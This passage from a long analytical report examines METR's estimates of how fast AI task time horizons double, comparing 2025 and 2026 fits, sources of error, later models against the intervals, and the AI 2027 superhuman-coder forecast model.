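The researchers chose one month, or 167 working hours, partly by analogy with new employees. They also wanted a horizon at which AI could have large economic effects or cause catastrophes. They drew on Richard Ngo's writing about AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do a task. He argued that such an AI would have to surpass humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries.

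Ngo's argument concerns AI that is good at nearly everything, whereas the forecast covers only fairly tidy software tasks. The researchers rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as having no way to check an answer or having to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and no task had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15 of them. Each extra feature lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points, though nobody knows whether that holds above 8 features.

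Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, and expected it to shorten the remaining wait for a one-month horizon. Their date for one-month tasks is therefore not a forecast of when AI research will be automated.

### Five sources of error

The 95% interval around the 207-day doubling time, 166 to 240 days, comes from resampling task families, tasks and attempts, so it leaves out the error from having only twelve models. For the date, the researchers ran a broader sensitivity analysis with five sources of error:

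| Source of error | What changes at random |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Which tasks are in the suite, since some are much easier for AI than others of the same length |
| Attempts | Which of a model's attempts at each task count |
| Models | Which models are in the fit, so that some count twice and others drop out |
| Method | The strength of the regularization, and whether large task families get less weight |
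| Human times | The length of every task, multiplied by a random factor typical of the spread in people's times |

METR refitted the trend line to 10,000 perturbed versions of the data for each source of uncertainty, then combined the sources into one distribution of dates. Tasks and attempts contributed most of the spread. The range of dates was narrow because the analysis gave little probability to doubling times much longer than eight months.

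METR repeated in its January 2026 note that noise in the human times had a minimal effect. This is expected if each task's error is independent, because such errors largely cancel over 170 tasks. But 21 of the tasks had only researchers' estimates of their length, and the note credits METR's Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the longer tasks lack measured times. People who estimate long tasks may well err in the same direction. If the estimates for long tasks are systematically off, METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025.

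The method row has a similar gap because it covers regularization strengths from 0.01 to 0.2 but not zero. It therefore couldn't have exposed the mistake that METR corrected a year later. The gap probably mattered little in 2025, when the best models' horizons were well within the range of task lengths in the suite.

The analysis left out some choices that affect the date. When the researchers gave partial credit for incomplete work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They thought this method overstated recent models' abilities, but if the original horizon was too low by that much, the date would come seven months earlier. Requiring a higher success rate changes the date more. Horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter and doubled at about the same pace, so the central estimate for a one-month horizon at that success rate would be 16 months later,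 in late 2030, which is after the two-year range ends.

### Two ranges in one paper

The revisions to the paper moved the date by about half a year, and the third version contains two different ranges:

| | March 2025 | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model in the fit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
| Frontier models | 11 | 12 |
| Doubling time | 212 days | 207 days |
| 95% interval | 171–249 days | 166–240 days |
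| Central estimate | late 2029 | mid-2029 |
| 80% range | late 2028 to early 2031 | mid-2028 to mid-2030, and mid-2028 to mid-2031 |

The range ending in mid-2030 fits the sensitivity analysis, which is about two years wide and centred on mid-2029. It also fits the doubling time. The fitted line pivots at the average release date of the twelve models, around mid-2023. Mid-2029 is six years later, or 10.6 doublings of 207 days. The line would reach 167 hours in spring 2028 at 166 days per doubling, and in mid-2030 at 240 days.

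The fitted line would reach one-month tasks in mid-2031 only if the doubling time were about 275 days, which is well outside the 95% interval. An error in the slope produces a long tail of late dates, so the range could plausibly extend further on the late side, but no calculation in the sensitivity analysis gives a three-year range ending in mid-2031. Most likely, someone incorrectly updated the old range of late 2028 to early 2031. A forecaster who wants the result of the 207-day fit should use mid-2028 to mid-2030.

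### Why the slope is better known than any one horizon

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's time horizon because errors in the horizons are correlated between models. Their figures support this argument only moderately.

Models' success rates across tasks have an average correlation of about 0.7. Much of that only reflects the fact that long tasks are hard for every model, which the fit already takes into account. When the researchers removed the part of each success rate that task length predicts, the correlation fell to about 0.4. If the horizons of two models have errors of the same size σ and correlation ρ, the error in the gap between them is

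σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

The error in the gap is smaller than σ, the error in one horizon, only if ρ is above 0.5. It is 0.77σ when ρ is 0.7 and 1.1σ when ρ is 0.4. The calculation is rough because these values of ρ are correlations between task scores, not between horizon errors. Still, METR's note describes the error bars for comparisons between models as only "a bit smaller" than those for single models.

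The correlation should be even weaker between models of very different ability. GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds depends on tasks that take people a few seconds, while o3's horizon of 110 minutes depends mostly on tasks that take them minutes to hours. A suite with unusually easy two-hour tasks would inflate o3's horizon without affecting GPT-2's.

The slope is fairly well known for a simpler reason, which is that horizons grew so much. Growth from 2 seconds to 110 minutes is 11.7 doublings. If the horizons at both ends could independently be wrong by a factor of two, the number of doublings between them would be wrong by about 12%. The published interval, from 20% below the estimate to 16% above it, is of the same order. The slope is therefore still the safer number, but this depends on the long span of the data.

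The oldest models therefore strongly affect the slope. GPT-2 came out more than four years before the average model in the fit, so doubling its horizon would lower the slope by about 6%, while doubling o3's would raise it by only 2%. Yet GPT-2's horizon rests on 66 very short tasks, of which it got 40% right, and some of these are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. METR concedes in its note that these tasks are of lower quality than some other easy benchmarks and that the error bars would be "super wide" without them. METR dismisses the difference between a horizon of 0.5 seconds and one of 3 seconds for GPT-2, but on a simple least-squares line, the doubling time would be about 186 days with 0.5 seconds and 214 with 3 seconds. The one-month dates would then be eight or nine months apart, which is tolerable for a forecast with a two-year range but not negligible.

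### Starting from a model instead of the line

A reader can also calculate a date from the 207-day doubling time and a recent model's horizon, without using the fitted line. o3 came out in April 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings short of 167 hours. At 207 days each, those doublings would take until December 2028, about half a year before the fitted line's date of mid-2029. Both calculations use the same doubling time, so the difference comes entirely from the starting horizon. The fitted line was at about one hour in April 2025, and o3 was almost a full doubling above it.

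The same calculation for other models in the fit gives quite different dates:

| Starting model | Release | 50% horizon | One-month date at 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 min | January 2030 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 29 min | August 2029 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 min | June 2029 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | May 2029 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 min | December 2028 |

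The choice of starting model moves the date by 13 months, over half the width of the published range. Some of that difference is noise. METR later measured o3's horizon at 78 minutes using new testing software, and with that figure the date calculated from o3 would be April 2029. But the dates get earlier with each newer model, which would happen only by chance if horizons had doubled every 207 days with random errors around the line. Either growth was faster in 2024 and early 2025, or the later models in this short list happened to do well.

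Kwa and colleagues noticed the same thing and repeated the sensitivity analysis with only the 2024 and 2025 models. In the March 2025 version, half the probability then fell in 2027 and early 2028, about two and a half years before the main estimate. They had much less confidence in this trend because it rested on six models. The doubling time for 2024 models alone was 104 days in that version and 143 days in the later version. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, those doubling times give dates of April 2027 and January 2028.

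The researchers' early work used only models from 2023 and 2024, which suggested a doubling time of six months, while the 2024 models alone suggested three months. They decided that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust, so they created the very short tasks to measure models back to 2019. The March 2025 version reports that the trend for 2023 to 2025, with a doubling time of 191 days, closely matched the longer trend. After the revision, the recent doubling time was 172 days, and the researchers wrote that recent growth may have been faster, though the difference was within the margin of error. METR has since re-estimated the trend with more models and tasks.

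### What the range leaves out

The researchers state in the caption to the sensitivity analysis that the analysis omits "future changes in the trend or external validity concerns", which they consider "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". If a majority means more than half of the variance, a range that included these sources would be at least 1.4 times as wide, or nearly three years. It could be much wider, since the recent trend alone moves the central estimate by more than the width of the published range.

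External validity is whether results on these tasks carry over to real work. None of the tasks involves other people or AI agents, few penalise a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. If horizons on real tasks were ten times shorter, the forecast date would be about two years later. The researchers offer this as a sign that the forecast is robust, but a two-year delay is as long as the full width of their forecast range.

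The researchers discuss three factors that could change the trend. First, companies had begun to train models to carry out long sequences of actions, which could keep speeding up growth or turn out to be a one-time gain. The researchers thought a speed-up more likely. Second, training compute had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and they expected limits on further growth to slow progress somewhat. Third, AI that helps with AI research would speed up progress. They did not quantify these effects, so the range does not include them.

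They also decided against a superexponential growth curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. They accept that horizons must eventually grow this way, because an AI that could do every task human experts can do would have an infinite horizon. But an exponential already explained at least 96% of the variance with two parameters, and with only twelve models they thought a more flexible curve would probably fit the noise. Thomas Kwa, the lead author, wrote in a forum discussion that a superexponential forecast would be too speculative for an academic paper, because it would rely heavily on prior beliefs, such as whether growth speeds up by 10% or 20% per doubling.

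The date depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. Suppose the trend line was at one hour in April 2025 and the next doubling took 207 days. If every later doubling also took 207 days, the one-month horizon would arrive in mid-2029. If each took 10% less time than the one before, it would arrive in May 2028. If each took 20% less, it would arrive in August 2027, and the horizon would become infinite in early 2028. No one can tell these cases apart with any confidence from the twelve data points.

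Kwa also thought a superexponential forecast was unnecessary because the dates from the two exponential trends, 2027 and 2029–2030, already roughly bracketed the researchers' uncertainty. Those dates do cover both superexponential cases above. But neither trend allows for growth slower than the average since 2019, so they leave little room for a later date. The published 80% range doesn't span both dates because it comes from the longer trend alone.

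### How the range travels

The caption's condition is easy to leave out when repeating the range. In the paper's own summary, the March 2025 range holds only if the trend continues and the results generalise to real tasks. A March 2026 summary of Kwa and colleagues on the Muratbuffalo blog gives mid-2028 to mid-2031 as the result of "extrapolating this trend", with a central estimate of mid-2029. The sentence omits the 80% probability and the warning about what the range leaves out, and it uses mid-2031, the end date that doesn't fit the analysis.

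*Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts the date for one-month tasks between 2027 and 2031, citing "the trend line". No single trend line in METR's paper gives that range. It seems to combine the early dates from the 2024–2025 models with the late end of the longer trend. The combined range may happen to express the uncertainty better than METR's official range, but the review doesn't give it a probability, so readers can't use later data to check whether it was too narrow.

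Other readers leave out the range. AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* uses the seven-month doubling time to project day-long horizons in 2028, week-long ones in 2030 and year-long ones around 2035, then notes that progress might be speeding up. It probably also counts hours differently from METR. METR's trend line reaches an eight-hour horizon around the start of 2027 and a 24-hour horizon about a year later, so a "day" in 2028 looks like a calendar day. A calendar week has 168 hours, which would make this week-long horizon almost the same as METR's month-long one.

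Even METR's own January 2026 note, which lists the one-month date among the paper's most important results, gives it as 2030 without a range. That year is somewhat later than the paper's central estimate.

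## Three doubling times from METR's January 2026 data

Kwa and colleagues suspected in 2025 that growth had sped up, but they had too few recent models to be sure. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the trend on its enlarged task suite and published three doubling times: about 197 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of which years to fit moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon by 13 months, while the published sampling error of the since-2023 fit moves it by about seven months.

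### The three fits

| Models released | Frontier models in the version 1.1 fit | Doubling time, version 1.0 (95% interval) | Doubling time, version 1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 14 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days (none published) |
| Since 2023 | 11 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | about 9 | 108.9 days (none published) | 88.6 days (none published) |

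METR re-measured 14 models, 11 of which were the best available when they came out. The fit to models released since 2019 also includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with their horizons from version 1.0, because rerunning them would have required major changes to the scaffold. METR doesn't give a count for the fit to models released since 2024, but two of the 11 appear to be 2023 versions of GPT-4, so that fit probably uses nine.

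The fastest doubling time has no published interval on either suite. If each model's horizon has an independent error of half a doubling, the nine models between May 2024 and November 2025 would give a rough 95% interval of about 76 to 106 days. This interval excludes any errors that the models share.

METR published no interval for its version 1.1 estimate of 196 days. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that estimate with an interval of 162 to 223 days, which METR published for version 1.0. The estimates for the two versions differ by less than a day, so the error is probably harmless.

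The doubling time in cybersecurity also depends on the starting year. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to hacking tasks and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

### What changed between the suites

For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The added tasks came from HCAST and had passed quality checks since the original paper. METR generally removed or revised tasks because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The change of testing software mattered less. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software, and their horizons were nearly the same. Most of the change in the results therefore comes from the tasks and from chance variation between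 runs.

The new suite left the doubling time since 2019 almost unchanged but shortened the one since 2023 by 21%. Older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
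| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Among these models, the two versions of GPT-4 account for roughly three quarters of the steepening, because their horizons changed a lot and they lie at the far end of the trend line. Their horizons are only a few minutes long, so they depend very little on how METR timed its eight-hour tasks, but they do depend on the range where human time is the poorest guide to difficulty. Fithian found that difficulty barely changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Under the new fit, the horizons of models at 2 to 15 minutes changed most, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

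The 131-day doubling time lies just inside the version 1.0 interval of 129 to 211 days, but the estimate should have moved less than it did. As METR points out, that interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 were already in version 1.0. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend. Resampling one suite can't reveal this kind of error, because every resample draws on the same tasks.

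The new suite has more tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of them have measured human times, down from six in the old suite.

### From a choice of years to a date

The dates below start from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026.

| Fit | Doubling time | 167 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | February 2028 | November 2031 |
| Since 2023, slow end of interval | 161 days | October 2027 | October 2030 |
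| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | June 2027 | December 2029 |
| Since 2023, fast end of interval | 107 days | March 2027 | March 2029 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | January 2027 | September 2028 |

For the nearer target, the dates from the three fits span 13 months, while the range from the since-2023 interval spans seven. For the farther target, the three dates span 38 months and the since-2023 range spans 19. The other two fits both give dates outside the since-2023 range.

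The interval is too narrow for this purpose because every round of METR's bootstrap fits one straight line to the same years, which assumes that growth was constant over them. Suppose horizons doubled every eight months until 2024 and every four months afterwards. With a million tasks, the bootstrap would give a very narrow interval around an average of perhaps six months, although horizons had never grown at that rate. More data would narrow the interval without improving the forecast. Resampling the models as well would help only a little, because each round would still fit a single line.

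One way to account for some of this uncertainty is to estimate from the data when the trend bends. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fits two joined lines to METR's frontier models and finds that they describe the data better than one, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. Across thousands of refits, each with a random fifth of the points deleted, the median date of the bend was April 2024. Half the dates fell between February and May 2024, but the 5th percentile was at the start of 2023. If the bend was in spring 2024, the since-2023 fit mixes more than a year of slow growth with the faster growth that followed. The since-2024 fit covers almost only the fast period, but choosing a starting year after seeing where the line bends tends to exaggerate the change.

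If a forecaster assigns each of the three doubling times a one-third chance of describing the next two years, the differences between them give the 167-hour date a standard deviation of 5.5 months. Sampling error, measured by the since-2023 interval, contributes a standard deviation of 1.7 months, so the choice of years accounts for about ten times as much variance. Equal weights are arbitrary, but the choice of years remains the larger source of variance unless the forecaster is almost certain which window is right.

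A long window reduces the effect of errors in any single model's horizon, but it relies on very old models whose horizons are hard to measure at all. *Think Fast* (2026) measured a related horizon, for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. The doubling time depended on an arbitrary minimum value for tiny horizons when the fit included GPT-2 and GPT-3, but hardly at all when it excluded them.

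A short window reflects current training methods but includes few models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the since-2023 doubling time, on the grounds that those are the years in which people have applied frontier AI to research, and carries its interval of 107 to 161 days into the calculations. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), published about three months earlier, uses seven months, or about 213 days, which is well above that interval. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, the since-2023 doubling time gives a one-month horizon in June 2027, and the seven-month doubling time gives one in April 2028.

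Cotra faced the same choice when forecasting the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. Unsure whether the recent trend was really faster, Cotra raised the median forecast from under 20 hours to 24, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours in November 2025, the doubling time since 2019 gives 20 hours by the end of 2026, the doubling time since 2023 gives 41 and the doubling time since 2024 gives 114. Cotra's median was therefore close to the result of the slowest trend, and the result of the fastest was far above the 80th percentile. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with nearly eleven months left in the year.

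### Later models against the 2025 interval

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes on version 1.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later with a horizon of 12 hours. The horizon therefore doubled about 3.6 times, or once every 97 days, which is far below the interval. At 207 days per doubling, the best horizon would have been about 3.2 hours by then, and at 166 days about 4.2 hours.

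This test uses two chosen points, one of which was a record. Other choices give longer doubling times, but still too short to fall within the interval. Stopping at Opus 4.5 gives 119 days, and starting from o3 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 115. METR reported in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, or one doubling every three and a half months.

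The task suite also changed between the two estimates. The change makes little difference to the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 59 minutes in the paper. Nobody has published a horizon for Opus 4.6 on the old suite, version 1.0. If the new suite lengthened its horizon by 55%, as it did GPT-5's, the old suite would have given 7.7 hours and a doubling time of 117 days. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the March 2026 correction. The earlier figure of 14.5 hours would have given a doubling time of 90 days.

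The wide interval for Opus 4.6 is a more serious problem. Its lower end, 5.3 hours, gives 144 days per doubling, still faster than 166 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is also uncertain, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. If the two errors are independent, growth exceeded the fast end of the 2025 interval by about two standard errors. On these two models alone, the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

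There was already a hint of this in the original data, where Kwa and colleagues found o3 significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and it stayed above when they changed the scoring method. Their bootstrap interval may still be right about average growth from 2019 to early 2025. It was much too narrow as a forecast for the following year, but the bootstrap was not designed for forecasting.

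### How an error in the newest models tilts the slope

METR's correction for noise in the task lengths reduces Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes but hardly changes the horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it lengthens the estimated doubling time. With the corrected figure, the horizon doubled 2.9 times in the same 346 days, or once every 118 days instead of every 97.

Correcting this one model's horizon affects the forecast in two ways. If the doubling time stayed at 97 days, the shorter starting horizon would delay the forecast date for a one-month horizon by about two months. But a forecaster who also calculated the doubling time from these two models would have to change both the starting horizon and the doubling time, which would move the date five months, from February to July 2027.

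Fitting a regression to many models reduces this effect. In the since-2023 fit, cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% would lengthen the doubling time by only about 3%. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded METR's since-2023 estimate on 20 February 2026 as 122.6 days, with an interval of 99.6 to 149.1. By then METR had added Opus 4.6, at its uncorrected 14.5 hours, and a few other recent models, which together shortened the estimate by 6%.

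An error in the estimate for Opus 4.6 can't explain the short doubling times in the January data, because the model came out later. However, METR calculated them before it found the regularization mistake, so they are probably a little too short.

### Whether growth really sped up

Tom Cunningham has warned that the lengths of long tasks may be misjudged, so the speed-up may not be real. If horizons had kept doubling every 196.5 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, the best model in February 2026 would have had a horizon of 3.4 hours, but Opus 4.6's was measured at 12. For misjudged lengths to explain the whole difference, the estimates for the tasks that determine Opus 4.6's horizon would have to be about 3.5 times too long, relative to those for one-hour tasks.

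A single estimate can easily be that far off, but for the whole group to be off by that much on average, the estimators would have to share a strong bias. METR's corrections don't come close to removing the speed-up. The harshest combination, which removes noise and uses only private tasks, puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at a little over five hours and the doubling time at about 140 days. But these corrections assume that the errors are random. If researchers consistently overestimate how long people take on long tasks, only timing more people on such tasks would show it.

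The flat stretch in difficulty that Fithian found is a better explanation for part of the speed-up. GPT-4o, the earliest frontier model in the since-2024 fit, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, and Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. Over 40% of the doublings between them were below 30 minutes, where a longer horizon required little extra ability. But the flat stretch can't explain the 97-day doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, because both models are above it.

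Measures that don't use human times also show faster growth. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a score of this kind rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in the index in the same month. The two results are unsurprisingly close, since both analyses use the same kind of score. The second analysis also finds an acceleration in METR's horizons, but of only 40%, in October 2024. The size of the speed-up in METR's horizons depends heavily on the method, and the since-2024 fit is 2.2 times as fast as the since-2019 fit.

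Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, using only data up to a given date, and checking how well each curve predicted later models. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's horizons, the index and a set of mathematics tests. The best description of these three used one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

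The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of machine-learning problems and showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch also notes that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models intensively. Much of AI research is harder to check, so a real speed-up on METR's tasks could still overstate the speed-up in research.

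If Epoch's two-line description is right, the 89-day doubling time is probably too short to extrapolate, because fitting a single line to models since 2024 counts the one-off jump as steady growth. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which put recent growth at tenfold a year, expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for a related reason: companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) so quickly once it uses a sizable share of their computing power. The post gives doubling times of 4 months for 2024–2025 models and 3 months for 2025 models alone. These look like METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, with each window labelled a year too late.

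One commenter on that post thought the slowdown was already visible in the 80% horizons, which seemed to have returned to their older slope after o3. Another thought the gap between the 50% and 80% trends suggested that noise had inflated the newest 50% horizons. The 80% horizons are a useful check because the strongest models' 80% horizons are still only one to three hours, well within the range of task lengths in the suite. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which raised the best 80% horizon from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes to 3.1 hours, so the apparent slowdown didn't last.

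In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that METR's 80% horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since o1-preview (September 2024), or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. These doubling times, 122 to 128 days, are much closer to METR's since-2023 figure than to its 89-day figure. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would grow to one month in May or June 2027. About four months is probably the best single doubling time for the recent past, since it holds at a second success rate and includes newer models.

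AISI's hacking tests support the same conclusion, but like METR's, they provide little data on long tasks. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have timed themselves on those six. Doubling-time estimates can also go out of date quickly. AISI's fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any one model gave a February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, still below the November figure. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

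## The AI 2027 forecast of a superhuman coder

A forecaster who doesn't know which of METR's doubling times will hold can give some weight to each. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) did this in *Timelines Forecast*, an April 2025 supplement to AI 2027. AI 2027 is a scenario from AI Futures Project in which an AI company automates its own research during 2027, and the supplement estimates when the leading company would first have a superhuman coder. The simpler of its models extends METR's trend, and with Lifland's inputs it gave a median of August 2027 and an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

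The range allows for large errors in the doubling time and the required horizon, but the simulation fixed the starting horizon and the rate at which doubling times shrink when growth is superexponential. Fixing the starting horizon hardly mattered, but fixing the rate removed most of the uncertainty about the required horizon from nearly half of the runs.

### The milestone and the inputs

A superhuman coder does all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and cheaper. The definition requires that 5% of the company's computing power be enough to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and that each agent finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. It also requires the agents to write and run experiments, but not to decide which ones are worth running.

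The simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates a date, and repeats this many times. All ranges in the table are 80% ranges, and horizons are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Single value |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5–9) | 4.5 months (2.5–9) | Random draw |
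| Required 80% horizon | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 to 4,000 hours) | Random draw |
| Odds of exponential, superexponential and subexponential growth | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% | Random choice |
| Change in each successive doubling time, if not exponential | 10% | 10% | Single value |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5–30) | 4 months (0.5–30) | Random draw, added |
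| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25–6) | 1.2 months (0.25–6) | Random draw, subtracted |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5–40) | 5.5 times (2–20) | Random draw |

The starting horizon is METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland and Jurkovic also fixed the success rate at 80%, because they could account for any uncertainty about that rate in the required horizon instead.

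Lifland and Jurkovic chose the doubling-time range by judgement. They considered METR's figures at the time, which were about 7 months for 2019 to 2025, 3.5 months from 2024 onward, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. They thought the longer trends were more robust but saw that the recent ones were faster, and settled on a median of 4.5 months. The lower end of their range equals the SWE-bench figure, which was probably too fast. The upper end is slower than any of these figures.

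Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% range is much wider than the 95% interval METR calculated for the long-run trend. Its upper end is 3.6 times its lower end, compared with about 1.5 times for METR's interval. METR's three doubling-time estimates from January 2026, about 2.9, 4.3 and 6.5 months, all fall inside Lifland and Jurkovic's range, and the since-2023 estimate of 4.3 months is close to its median.

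Lifland first estimated that an AI would need a horizon of about 6 months on real coding work, timed against the best humans, with an 80% range from 1 week to 12 years. He then raised the median and the range to fit METR's tasks. Those tasks are tidier than real work, and the people whose times set their lengths were slower than a company's best engineers, so a given horizon on METR's suite represents less ability than the same horizon on real work. The adjustment multiplies the median by 20, which adds 4.3 doublings, or 19 months at 4.5 months per doubling.

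Jurkovic set the requirement much lower. By METR's measure, the people who timed the tasks have a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform humans at many coding tasks well before its horizon reaches years. The two medians, 1.5 months and 10 years, are 6.3 doublings apart. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that difference alone shifts the forecast by 28 months.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland recalls thinking that growth would probably be superexponential. But he gave the two main growth curves similar probabilities because he wasn't sure the data supported his view and knew that other people disagreed.

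### What makes the range wide

The effect of each input is easiest to see with a constant doubling time and no speed-ups from AI. Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours (ten work-years) takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months at 4.5 months per doubling.

When the doubling time varies across its 80% range and everything else stays at its median, the wait ranges from 41 to 147 months. Varying the required horizon across its range instead gives 42 to 104 months. If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the wait lengthens or shortens by one doubling time, or 4.5 months.

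Together, these effects produce a standard deviation of about 57 months if the errors are independent and the ranges are lognormal, as they were in the simulation. The doubling time alone accounts for 67% of the variance and the required horizon for 26%. The remaining 7% comes from their interaction, because a higher required horizon adds more months when doublings are slow.

Leaving out the error in the starting horizon made the forecast only slightly narrower. METR describes a 95% interval of a factor of two each way as usual. Including an error of that size would add 0.3% to the variance and two or three days to the standard deviation. With Jurkovic's narrower range for the required horizon, it would add 0.8% to the variance.

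The starting horizon matters less here than in the earlier calculation for Opus 4.6 and a one-month target, where it accounted for nearly half of the variance. That target had a known length and was less than four doublings away. Lifland's target is 16 doublings away, and he considers it plausible that it is 7 doublings nearer or farther.

A bias in the starting horizon could still matter because it would move the median. METR later found that other reasonable ways of fitting its data raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. If the same were true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the wait with a constant doubling time would be up to 4.5 months shorter.

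### An infinite horizon after 45 months

In the superexponential runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, the second takes 0.9D, the third 0.81D, and so on. The time for n doublings is a geometric series:

T(n) = D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = D × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds D/0.1, or ten times the first doubling time. If D is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after April 2025, in January 2029. This date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required horizon, because neither appears in D/0.1.

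Solving the same equation for the horizon t months after the start gives

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

The horizon reaches about 24 hours halfway through the 45 months. It passes ten work-years in month 37 and 1,200 work-years in month 41.

The table compares this curve with a constant doubling time. Each row changes one input and leaves the others at Lifland's medians, and all rows still exclude speed-ups from AI.

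| Input changed | Wait with constant doubling time | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 months | 37 months |
| Doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months | 41–147 months | 21–74 months |
| Required horizon, 1 month to 1,200 years | 42–104 months | 28–41 months |
| Starting horizon, a factor of two either way | 69–78 months | 36–38 months |
| Reduction per doubling, 5% to 15% | – | 28–51 months |

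Lifland's range for the required horizon spans a factor of 14,400. Going from the bottom of that range to the top moves the date by 62 months with a constant doubling time, but by only 13 months on the superexponential curve. On that curve, raising the requirement beyond 1,200 years, however far, adds at most another four months. In these runs, the wide range for the required horizon hardly affects the width of the date range.

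This would be reasonable if there were good evidence for a rate of 10%. Lifland and Jurkovic argued only for superexponential growth in general, because METR's recent trend was faster and because going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one day to two. Neither argument gives a particular rate. Changing the rate from 5% to 15% moves the date by 23 months, more than the whole range for the required horizon does. The April simulation sampled the required horizon but not the rate, so it left out the more important uncertainty.

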